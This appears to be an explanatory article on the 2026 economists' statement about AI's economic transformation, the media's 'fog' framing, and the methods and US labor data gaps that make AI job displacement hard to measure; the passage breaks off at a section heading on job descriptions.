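# "Driving in the fog": the 2026 economists' statement and the missing data on AI and jobs

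## What did the economists sign, and what does it say about missing data?

"We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" is an 88-word open letter that more than 200 economists and AI researchers published on July 13, 2026. The signatories warn that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they want economists, governments and technology companies to start preparing. At the time, economists were still arguing over whether AI had begun to put people out of work. Payroll records suggested that employment was shrinking among young workers in the jobs AI seemed best able to do, but national employment figures looked close to normal. Economists also disagreed about whether anyone had good enough data to settle the question.

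News coverage quickly linked the statement to that argument about data, and the phrase "driving in the fog" stuck. The statement does not mention data. Nor did its hundreds of signatories say in it that they didn't know what AI was doing to the labor market, though some headlines gave that impression. Individuals complained about the data and asked for more of it in comments around the statement and in earlier documents.

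### The text

The statement makes three points in four sentences. It opens with the claim that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years."

The signatories foresee a possible economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" on a "vastly shorter time frame". Their example of an opportunity is "major gains in living standards", and their example of a risk is "large-scale job displacement". Displacement means the loss of existing jobs because AI does the work. It differs from a fall in hiring, because a company that stops recruiting graduates leaves them worse off but displaces nobody.

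The statement's last point is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" on two tasks. One is to "understand the economics of transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy on the scale just described. The other is to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer the technology so that it "complements humans and benefits society". AI complements workers when it makes their labor more valuable, and substitutes for them when it takes over their work.

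The statement qualifies every prediction with "may" or "could" and gives no probabilities or estimate of how many jobs might go. It uses "must" only when demanding action, and it names no bill, budget or agency. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* explained that the organizers won such broad agreement by keeping the statement "tight and vague". Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* also found no specific request in it. This vagueness has drawn criticism, and it also limits what anyone can fairly claim the signatories agreed on.

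### The organizers and the signatories

Four economists organized the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University; Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The press release announcing it, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories at publication, including 16 Nobel laureates. An early Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), put the number of laureates at 15.

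The list then grew quickly. On July 15, Forbes (2026) counted close to 1,800 endorsers, and Axios reported that the total was approaching 2,000. The "200 economists" in the headlines are the people who had signed by the day of release, and a fair number of them are not economists.

The laureates include Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Michael Spence, and The Decoder also lists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke. Axios noted that the signatories range politically from Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the right, and include former officials such as Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers, also signed. So did Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

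### Why skeptics signed

Acemoglu and Johnson, who teach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and shared the 2024 Nobel in economics, attracted the most comment. Ben Casselman of the New York Times, quoted in Platformer, wrote that both had been prominent AI skeptics. Brynjolfsson told Casselman there had been "a notable change in the profession".

The economics blogger Noah Smith, who refused to sign, quotes Acemoglu's explanation for signing in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. The organizers approached Acemoglu with a draft that he "did not feel like" he could sign. He helped revise it, then signed chiefly because he agreed with the ending, about steering AI toward complementing people, which he wrote that he has argued for over more than a decade. Smith guesses that Acemoglu contributed the steering clause, since the same idea runs through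 *Power and Progress*, the book Acemoglu wrote with Johnson. Acemoglu has not confirmed which words he changed. But by his own account, the organizers altered the text before he would sign it, so his signature is weaker evidence that he changed his views than much of the coverage implied.

Acemoglu has also become more worried. He still doubts that AI will advance as quickly as its promoters claim, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. But he told the Times that if AI did to office work what robots did to factory work, only faster, it "would be really disruptive, really costly for people's livelihoods". In remarks Fortune (2026) published in August, he praised the leading models' progress in coding and mathematics but also treated future job loss as a legitimate fear.

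Three months before the statement, Johnson told Curran (2026), a Bloomberg reporter, that AI's current path led to "a net loss of good jobs", though not to mass unemployment. Electricity took about 35 years to have its full effect because companies had to build new factories around it. He expected AI to take far less time because it travels over networks that already exist. He also drew a lesson from social media. Governments let the companies proceed, intending to fix any problems later, but by then the companies were powerful and people's habits had changed. He therefore wanted the debate about redirecting AI to happen now, although he called the productivity claims for AI "a bit exaggerated". MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a notice from the research center he directs with Acemoglu and David Autor, quotes only the third point of the statement.

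Other economists had been moving in the same direction, according to an April article in the New York Times that the Oman Observer ran as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon would. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago traced his change of mind to late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step. Others were persuaded by the coding tools and autonomous agents of the following year or so. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania thought AI had not "hit the labor market yet", "but I think it's coming".

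That position is fully compatible with the statement. An economist could sign it while believing that AI had so far displaced almost nobody. Economists' forecasts also remained divided. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, taken a month earlier, in which half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain.

### Where the fog came from

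The statement comes closest to mentioning missing data in its clause about understanding "the economics of transformative AI". The clause is mild, and even Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of Brynjolfsson's who declined to sign, endorsed it enthusiastically in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, where he went through the statement phrase by phrase. He objected to the part about steering. People can agree that economists should understand AI better but disagree about the obstacle, because the statement doesn't specify whether it is weak theory, too few economists working on the problem, or poor statistics.

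The press release is longer and goes a little further. Its writers summarize the statement as a call to "deepen research on AI's economic impacts" and add comments from six people. One of them, Cunningham, said, "We are driving in the fog". He added that it was extraordinarily hard to anticipate what would happen next, and that the time was right for "a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation".

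Cunningham was talking about the difficulty of seeing the future, as a driver in fog cannot see the road ahead, rather than the difficulty of measuring the present. His earlier writing supports this reading. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, written in October 2025 after a conference on AI, Cunningham (2025) listed five things the field needed more of. Forecasts of economic impacts came first, followed by theories and then metrics of what AI systems can do. The list did not include better employment statistics. Better statistics might well improve the forecasts, but that claim needs an argument, and Cunningham does not give one in his two sentences in the press release.

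*We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune on the day of the release, opened with Cunningham's fog remark but attributed it to Korinek. The Next Web credited it correctly. Korinek's actual comment in the press release has a different emphasis. He said that steam, electricity and computers each left societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may leave only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cunningham stresses how little anyone can foresee, while Korinek argues that people should not let this delay them.

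Brynjolfsson told the New York Times in an interview that getting better data was among his highest priorities, Platformer reports. Casselman, the Times reporter, wrote that a lack of reliable data had been "a major obstacle for researchers" and that different measures gave conflicting results on whether AI was causing job losses and for whom. The clearest link between the statement and the missing data is therefore one organizer's stated priority and one journalist's explanation of it. More than 40 economists and policy experts had made specific requests, naming agencies and surveys, when they wrote to the US Secretary of Labor in September 2025.

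### Was it a confession?

Most headline writers treated the statement as a warning. Karpf, a critic of the letter, quotes a New York Times headline in which economists and tech leaders warn of "A.I. Threats". Fortune's technology newsletter ran Nusca's (2026) *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement*. The statement does contain a warning, but both headlines omit the gains in living standards that the signatories mention alongside the risks.

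Other outlets presented the statement as an admission. Lichtenberg's article ran under the headline that hundreds of economists "admit they're flying blind on AI", and he called the statement "a demand for the infrastructure to see clearly". The Next Web wrote that 200 economists had "just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy" and called the statement a confession.

Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson, one of the organizers, used the phrase "flying blind" at the launch of a dashboard he built with the payroll company ADP, when he was arguing for "timely, trusted evidence" about where AI creates value and where it disrupts work. The Fortune headline attributes this phrase from another occasion to hundreds of people. It appears beneath a quotation from a second organizer that the article credits to a third. Some of the article's other evidence for the "fog" comes from Torsten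 Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who did not sign the statement.

The reading has some basis. A call to "act now to understand" something implies that it isn't yet understood, so anyone who signed accepted that economists know too little about what very powerful AI would do. Brynjolfsson was blunter in the press release: "AI capabilities are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications." Spence referred to a high level of uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects. Counting Cunningham, three of the six people quoted described a lack of knowledge outright, but none of the six mentioned data. Agrawal called for redesigned political and economic institutions, and Acemoglu welcomed the call for redirecting AI.

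The confession, then, fairly describes Brynjolfsson and Cunningham, since each said something close to it under his own name, but it goes too far as a description of 200 people. Buie-Moltz notes in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that the statement reflects the views of its individual signatories, and the only words they all share are the 88 in the text. There, the signatories acknowledge uncertainty about the coming decade, but they don't say that economists are unable to measure what AI is doing to jobs now.

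Economists have some evidence of AI's current effects on jobs, but it is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff mostly completed in June 2026, reports that effects on the labor market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed" (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). This finding is tentative, and the harder question is how large the effects could be without being detected.

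### Exposure, usage and adoption

The conflicting measures that Casselman mentioned come partly from researchers counting different things under similar names. Three terms are easy to confuse:

- AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.
- AI usage is what researchers observe people in an occupation doing with AI, for example from records of their conversations with a chatbot.
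- AI adoption is an employer's use of AI in its business.

Measures of exposure, usage and adoption can give different results for a single workplace. Suppose a telemarketing company has bought no AI tools, but a few of its staff draft their scripts with a chatbot on their own phones. The occupation may score high on exposure and the staff show some usage, while the company truthfully reports no adoption in a survey. According to the April article in the Times, workers report using AI at higher rates than companies do, which suggests that many workers are trying the tools on their own initiative.

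Exposure, usage and adoption are not the same as displacement. By some estimates in the same article, as many as 70% of jobs are exposed to AI in some way, but most of the people in those jobs are not about to be laid off, because a job usually involves several tasks and AI can reliably do only some of them. Even where all three are high and employment is falling, something else may be the cause.

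## What would show that AI, and not something else, displaced workers?

To find out whether AI displaced workers, an economist has to compare how many people work in an occupation now with how many would if generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code, had never arrived. The difference is AI's effect. Employers' records can supply the first number, but nobody can observe the second, which economists call the counterfactual, so every study of AI and jobs has to estimate it.

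The monthly employment figures don't show how many jobs would have been lost without AI. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of a report that the technology sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year. It doesn't follow that AI coding tools displaced 57,000 software developers, since some or all of those jobs might have been lost anyway.

Employers' explanations for job cuts are hard to trust. Brookings, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a review of the research that chief executives are under pressure to show that they use AI, and that blaming AI for layoffs is less embarrassing than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Goldschlag (2026) notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that a company may make other investments after adopting AI. The longer ago it adopted AI, the harder it is for even honest managers to say which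 change altered the number of staff.

### How AI can lower or raise employment

A company that needs less labor can lay people off, hire fewer people, or leave jobs unfilled when someone quits. If a department of 100 loses 15 people in a year and replaces five, it shrinks to 90 without laying anyone off. Human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and "hiring avoidance" than in layoffs, according to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from a Stanford policy institute. Counting only layoffs would miss most of these effects.

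AI can also raise employment by making a product cheaper. Suppose AI lets each translator at an agency finish twice as many pages, and the agency cuts its prices. If orders rise by 50%, the agency needs 25% fewer translators, but if orders triple, it needs 50% more.

Brookings notes that new occupations added to employment in earlier waves of technology, particularly where the technology helped people do their work instead of automating it. Researchers who track existing occupations will tend to miss such jobs. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reports an estimate by The Economist that AI created a million new US jobs, but estimating gains requires a counterfactual just as estimating losses does.

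Job gains and losses can cancel out inside one company. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, concluded that if AI had sharply reduced job advertisements in some occupations, companies had so far made up for it by advertising other jobs. Those other jobs may not help people trained for the occupations that shrank.

### What else changed around 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many researchers use that month to divide "before AI" from "after AI". But several other things affected the same jobs at around the same time. Economists call these confounders, because researchers can mistake their effects for AI's.

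Interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising them quickly in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing is expensive, companies postpone projects that pay off only years later, including a lot of software development.

Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were due to slow down. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational companies, most of them large and long established. In 2021, the companies' monthly hiring of technical workers rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of their technical staff. Hiring began falling in March 2022, well before these companies could buy the AI coding tool that Raymond and Dillon studied.

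Remote work may have hurt beginners in particular. People learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so a new graduate is worth less to a company whose staff work from home. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to have high AI exposure.

A tax change affected software more directly. From 2022, US companies could no longer immediately deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development. The Stanford payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mentions that this may have restrained hiring.

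Disrupted schooling is the hardest of these to account for. Many people who entered the labor market after 2022 had studied through the pandemic, and employers may have found them less well prepared. Comparing only occupations that require similar education would help adjust for this, but it could also remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be best at the knowledge that formal education teaches. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat their estimates with and without this adjustment as the two ends of a range.

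Brookings also lists tariffs and some occupations' reliance on immigrant workers as possible factors. Some researchers believe that interest rates or remote work explain more of the decline in hiring than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tested several of these explanations against payroll records.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

One common research design uses occupations less exposed to AI to estimate what employment would have been without it. Researchers rank occupations by exposure, track employment in each group, and check whether the more exposed group fell behind after AI arrived.

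In an invented example, exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100,000 people. Three years later, employment has fallen 8% to 92,000 in the exposed occupations and grown 2% to 102,000 in the others. If the exposed occupations had also grown 2%, they would employ 102,000 people, so they are 10,000 jobs short. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, larger than the 8% fall, because it also includes the 2% growth that the exposed occupations didn't have.

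This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Suppose exposed jobs had already grown 4 points more slowly than the others over the three years before AI. If this pre-trend would have continued without AI, AI accounts for only 6 of the 10 points. If higher interest rates also reduced exposed jobs by 4 points more than the others, AI accounts for only 2 points.

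| What would have happened without AI (invented figures) | Gap without AI | Gap left for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups grow alike | 0 points | 10 points |
| Exposed jobs keep growing 4 points more slowly | 4 points | 6 points |
| The same lag, plus 4 points from interest rates | 8 points | 2 points |
| Exposed jobs keep growing 4 points faster | −4 points | 14 points |

Every row uses the same employment figures but a different assumption about what would have happened without AI, and the answer ranges from 2 to 14 points as a result. The adjustments can also overlap. If rising interest rates had also caused the earlier lag, an economist who subtracted both would subtract the same 4 points twice.

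*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which applies the same design to companies' productivity, includes the usual tests of this assumption. It checks whether the groups moved together before November 2022, compares companies only within the same industry, and drops the most exposed industries to see whether the result holds. These tests help, but two groups that moved together for years can still diverge because of something else that arrives at the same time as AI.

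Researchers also can't always extend an old trend into the future. Among young workers in the Stanford payroll data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed up to mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. It isn't obvious which part of that history to project forward.

AI may have affected the comparison group too. In the invented example, if 1,000 of the 102,000 people in less exposed jobs are there only because AI kept them out of exposed ones, each group would have numbered 101,000 without AI. AI would then have reduced exposed jobs by 9,000, not 10,000, and since 1,000 people found other work, the net loss would be 8,000. If AI affected both groups equally, for example through a general boom in spending, that effect would not show up in the comparison.

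*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a credible test needs data on actual adoption, not just exposure scores.

### Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that do not

The other main design does use adoption, comparing hiring at companies that have started using AI with hiring at companies that haven't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this design promising but list four difficulties, crediting a 2026 paper by Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink: selection into adoption, poor measurement, anticipation, and spillovers to other companies.

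Selection means that companies choose whether to adopt AI, and the ones that do were different to begin with. An exposure score at least doesn't depend on how business is going, but adoption does. Dominski and Lee (2025) point out in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that whether people use AI depends partly on company policy and the state of the labor market.

Raymond and Dillon show how badly this can mislead. They compared companies that eventually bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with companies that never did, before and after November 2022. The buyers' technical hiring fell 10.1% relative to the others, but their technical headcount rose 6.7%, so AI could appear to have either destroyed jobs or created them. Both results came largely from the buyers' unusually fast hiring in 2021. Their hiring then slowed, while the people they had already recruited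 stayed on the payroll. SIEPR cites another study in which employment grew 10% in the two years after companies adopted AI, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how fast those companies were growing beforehand.

Measurement is poor partly because nobody has settled what counts as adopting AI. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, asks whether a company has adopted AI if 1% or 10% of its employees use it, and whether the free version counts. Misclassifying companies usually hides an effect, because if employees of the supposed non-adopters also use chatbots, the researcher is comparing AI users with other AI users and will find little difference.

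Comparing a company's hiring before and after it adopts AI can miss part of the effect, because a company that expects to buy an AI system next year may stop recruiting this year. Companies that never adopt AI may also hold off hiring as a precaution.

Spillovers can bias in either direction a comparison between companies that adopt AI and companies that don't. If an adopter grows by taking customers from a competitor, which then cuts staff, the comparison makes AI look good for employment even though the jobs have only moved. The comparison can also overstate job losses across the economy, because workers whom adopters no longer hire may find work at companies without AI.

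### A natural experiment

Chandar's ideal solution to the selection problem is an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly chosen businesses, so that chance decides who adopts early, and then tracks their employment for months or years. Spillovers would still be a problem, because the businesses without discounts would compete with the others for the same customers and workers.

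Raymond and Dillon found that the dates of software contract reviews affected when companies adopted Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, almost as a lottery would. All the companies in their sample already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, and met its sales staff for scheduled contract reviews. Copilot went on sale to large organizations in January 2023. Buying such a tool involves a big company's lawyers, security staff and purchasing department, and a contract review already brings them together. Companies with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner. Because they had set their review dates before it went on sale, the timing had little to do with their hiring plans.

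A year after their reviews, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Because the reviews had prompted only about a fifth of companies to adopt Copilot, Raymond and Dillon scaled up the result and estimated that it cut quarterly technical hiring at those companies by 29%, from about 55 people to 39. The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Departures did not rise and total technical headcount did not measurably change, so there was no sign of displacement.

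Two checks make a hidden confounder less likely. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on hiring for jobs such as accounting. Raymond and Dillon also ruled out companies timing their purchases around the review. Each month, about 4% of companies without Copilot bought it, and this rate did not rise as the review approached. Some companies could still have slowed hiring because they expected AI to improve in general.

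The result covers one tool at mostly large companies up to June 2025. Other causes may also have played a large part. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to a wider downturn in those occupations.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) dealt with selection by assigning European companies the adoption rates of similar US companies, so that a European company's own success would not affect the rate it was assigned. It found no adverse effect on employment. This method is less convincing than the contract dates because, if an industry was booming in both the US and Europe, its US adoption rate could reflect the boom.

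### What useful data need

Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify three properties that data on AI and jobs should combine: timeliness, detail about workers, and records that someone can verify.

Evidence needs to be timely because AI tools change within months. A careful estimate of how 2023 coding assistants affected hiring may be a poor guide to the effects of the AI agents that companies use now.

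The data have to be broken down by at least age and occupation. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford payroll sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total.

Verifiable records usually means administrative data, which are kept for another purpose, such as payroll, tax or unemployment insurance. Employers have good reason to keep payroll entries accurate because they use them to pay people. Online profiles and job advertisements are weaker evidence. AI may even have distorted the advertisements, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

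Even with data that has all three properties, researchers can't compare adopters with non-adopters unless they know which companies use AI. The Stanford team can't add that information to its payroll records because the company identifiers are anonymous. Raymond and Dillon had the opposite problem. They had GitHub's own records of who bought Copilot, but their employment figures came mainly from LinkedIn profiles.

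## What do official US labor statistics leave out?

No regular US government source on jobs combines timely figures, workers' ages and occupations, and information on which employers use AI. The monthly household survey records age and occupation but samples too few people to show what is happening to young workers in a single occupation. Employers' records cover far more people, but most omit workers' occupations.

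Beech (2026) reviewed data sources on AI and jobs for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organization, in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. She concluded that they can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. Most of these sources come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau. This table draws mainly on her review.

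| Source | What it records | How often and how late | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People's work and job searches, with age and occupation | Monthly, about 3 weeks late | Enough respondents to study small groups |
| Payroll survey (CES) | Jobs, hours and pay by industry | Monthly, about 3 weeks late | Age, occupation, the self-employed |
| Job openings survey (JOLTS) | Openings, hires and departures by industry | Monthly | Occupation |
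| Occupational wage survey (OEWS) | Jobs and pay by occupation and industry | Yearly, about 6 months late | Age, independent contractors |
| Linked employer-employee records (LEHD) | Who works for whom, and for how much | Quarterly, 4 to 6 months late | Occupation |
| Unemployment insurance claims | People who file for benefits | Weekly | Unemployed people who can't or don't file |
| Mass-layoff notices (WARN) | Large layoffs and plant closures | Before the layoff | Small employers, remote workers, hiring cuts |
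| O*NET | The tasks and skills in each occupation | Irregular, with some data from 2006 | Numbers of workers, change over time |

### The household survey

The official unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS). Census Bureau interviewers visit or phone about 60,000 eligible households each month and ask what work each member did during one week, and whether anyone without a job was looking for one. A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight, and returns for four more, so researchers can compare many of the same people a year apart.

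Someone counts as unemployed only if they had no job during the survey week and had actively looked for one in the previous month. A computer science graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a café counts as employed. One who gives up looking for work counts as outside the labor force. Neither adds to the unemployment rate, even if AI is why nobody hired them as programmers.

Because the CPS records occupation, a researcher could count young programmers directly instead of relying on the unemployment rate, but the survey reaches few of them. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. Fewer than 50 changed responses could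 move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The national rate is the figure the CPS measures best, so its estimates for young programmers are less reliable.

### How a 4% fall disappears

The CPS sample gets small quickly when it is split by occupation. In a hypothetical occupation that employs 1.4 million people, if each respondent represents 3,500 people, the survey would include about 400 workers in a given month. Researchers call a group defined by occupation, age or both a cell.

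The survey picks households at random, so another sample drawn in the same month might include 385 of these workers, or 420. BLS's *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates* calls this variation sampling error and measures it with the standard error, which is roughly how far a typical estimate is from the true value. For a simple count of people, the standard error is about the square root of the count, so a count of 400 has a standard error of about 20, or 5%.

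Measuring a change over a year takes two counts, and both contain sampling error. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(20² + 20²), or about 28 people, which is 7% of the cell. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, or about 14% of the cell either way.

If employment in the occupation fell by 4%, 56,000 jobs would disappear, but the sample would lose only 16 people on average, leaving 384. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the before and after counts by 28 people, so the survey could easily show employment growing.

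The estimates are even less precise for young workers. If a tenth of the people in this occupation are aged 22 to 25, only 40 of them are in the sample, and a 4% fall would reduce that number by fewer than two. The standard error of one count is then about 16%, and the change over a year is uncertain by about 44% either way.

| Workers in the cell (invented) | Standard error of one count | Margin for a change between two samples |
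|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16% | 44% either way |
| 400 | 5% | 14% either way |
| 4,800 | 1.4% | 4% either way |

The margin of error for a cell of *n* respondents is 1.96 × √(2/*n*). A 4% fall would only just reach that margin in a cell of about 4,800 respondents, representing nearly 17 million workers, and few single occupations are anywhere near that large.

The calculation treats the CPS as a simple random sample of individuals, whereas the Census Bureau samples whole households from selected areas and then weights their answers, which usually makes the errors larger. It also treats the two samples as independent, but because of the four-month rotation, about half the households due for interview in any month were also in the sample a year earlier. This overlap makes the real estimates of change somewhat more precise. BLS generally uses 90% confidence instead of 95%, which would narrow the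 margins to about 12% and 37%. None of these figures accounts for people who refuse to take part or describe their occupation inaccurately.

Researchers can reduce the error by averaging several months of data or grouping similar occupations. Averaging delays the result, and twelve months of interviews contain much less than twelve times the information of one month because many of the same people answer repeatedly. Grouping can hide a sharp fall in one occupation behind growth in another.

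A CPS study that finds no significant change in employment among a group of 400 people is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a sample that small can't reliably detect a drop of 5% or even 10%.

### Fewer people answer

Not all of the 60,000 households respond. The CPS response rate fell from 87% to 69% between 2015 and 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The main reasons, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, are privacy concerns, difficulty reaching people, and people being unavailable when an interviewer does reach them.

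The rate dropped further after the federal government shutdown of autumn 2025. In February 2026, it was roughly 66%, 3 percentage points below its September level, according to *More than Missing Data*, Miller and Pitts's (2026) analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The long decline would have brought it close to that level anyway.

But Miller and Pitts found that households that joined the survey after the shutdown were responding at unusually low rates, which was offset by slightly higher response than expected among those that had joined before it. The last of the earlier households leave the sample by January 2027. If the newer ones keep responding at lower rates, the overall rate will fall faster.

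A smaller sample makes every estimate less precise. Twenty years ago, BLS could detect a change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate within one month, but it now needs two months of data. GAO found that BLS had also relaxed its precision standard. Until April 2025, the survey had to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.2 points to be statistically significant. The threshold is now 0.3 points.

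Low response can also bias the results if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Miller and Pitts cite a 2021 study by Cai and Baker, who found that people who had reported being unemployed or outside the labor force were more likely to be missing from later interviews. That would make unemployment look lower than it is. The studies GAO reviewed found only limited bias in key figures such as the national unemployment rate, but none tested for it after 2021. A bias that barely affects the national rate could also matter a great deal for small groups, such as young workers in one occupation.

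In June 2024, the head of BLS announced a cut of 5,000 households from the survey's sample, starting in 2025, to save money, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Jobs Household Survey Size to Be Cut Amid Budget Constraints* (2024). But BLS still gave the sample as approximately 60,000 households in October 2026.

### What employers report

The monthly payroll survey, officially called Current Employment Statistics, is much larger than the CPS. It covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, according to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. Its size makes it far better at measuring total employment. BLS estimates that a monthly change must reach about 136,000 jobs to be statistically significant in the payroll survey, and about 600,000 people in the CPS.

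In the federal payroll survey, employers report how many people they paid, for how many hours and how much, but the published figures have no breakdown by age or occupation. If an insurance company cuts 50 claims clerks and hires 50 salespeople, its employee count stays the same. The survey also excludes the self-employed, so a translator who loses a staff job and goes freelance is no longer counted.

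Early payroll figures are provisional because many employers report late. BLS revises each month's figure twice as more replies arrive. Once a year, it also corrects the series against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. For example, according to GAO, BLS first reported that employers added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000, a year and a half after the first report.

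A single month of jobs data supports few conclusions. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs that month. It also reports that revisions lowered the September and October figures by a total of 78,000. With a margin of error of about 136,000, the true November figure could be between a loss of 142,000 and a gain of 130,000.

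The yearly corrections can be large too. In February 2026, BLS lowered its estimate of employment in March 2025 by 0.5%. The published total had been wrong for most of a year by more than many plausible estimates of AI's effect on overall employment so far. The response rate for the survey behind these estimates has also fallen, from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025.

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS, counts hires and departures separately, so it can show hiring cuts that a count of layoffs would miss. But its estimates are by industry, not occupation, and come from a sample that Beech puts at roughly 16,000 workplaces. If banks stopped hiring junior programmers and hired more branch staff, total hiring in banking might not change.

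The yearly Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey is the most detailed employer source on occupations. It can show that the country has fewer programmers than a year earlier, but not whether the drop was among younger or older workers. If employers replaced beginners with an equal number of experienced workers, the occupation's employment count wouldn't change. The results also take about six months to appear, and because the survey is yearly, they don't show which month a decline began.

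The Census Bureau's American Community Survey does combine age with occupation, and it offers more geographic detail than the CPS, but it too appears only once a year. It measures income over the previous 12 months, so it can't show when in that period someone's pay fell.

### Records that exist for other reasons

Administrative data avoid the problem of small samples. Employers report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter so that the state can run unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) program combines these records, using Social Security numbers to link workers to their employers, and adds details about the workers from other government files.

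LEHD comes closer than any other official source to what a study of displacement needs. Researchers can follow someone who leaves a company through a period without work and into the next job, and see whether the new job pays less. They could do this separately for younger and older workers. But the records don't include the person's occupation. They distinguish a software developer from a receptionist at the same company only by pay and personal details, although AI may affect the two jobs very differently. Some states have started to collect job titles, but most of the country's wage records have none.

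The data also arrive 4 to 6 months late, and some LEHD products take far longer. On November 5, 2026, the Census Bureau added 2024 figures to its LEHD data on where people live and work, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

Unemployment insurance claims come out every week, faster than the other sources here, but they count only people who file. Independent contractors usually can't file, nor can people who have used up their benefits, and others don't know they qualify. Beech cites a BLS estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. The most serious omission for measuring AI's effects may be new graduates. People who have never held a job generally can't claim benefits, so if AI closes off entry-level hiring, the people it affects most will not appear in the claims data.

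Mass-layoff notices also leave out many job cuts. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance warning of mass layoffs and plant closures. The notices go to state and local governments, which don't pass them on to the federal government. They exclude remote workers, small employers and contractors. Companies also don't have to report jobs they cut by not replacing people who quit.

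Tax records fill one of these gaps, because they include what independent contractors earn. Researchers typically wait one to two years for them.

### Old descriptions of jobs

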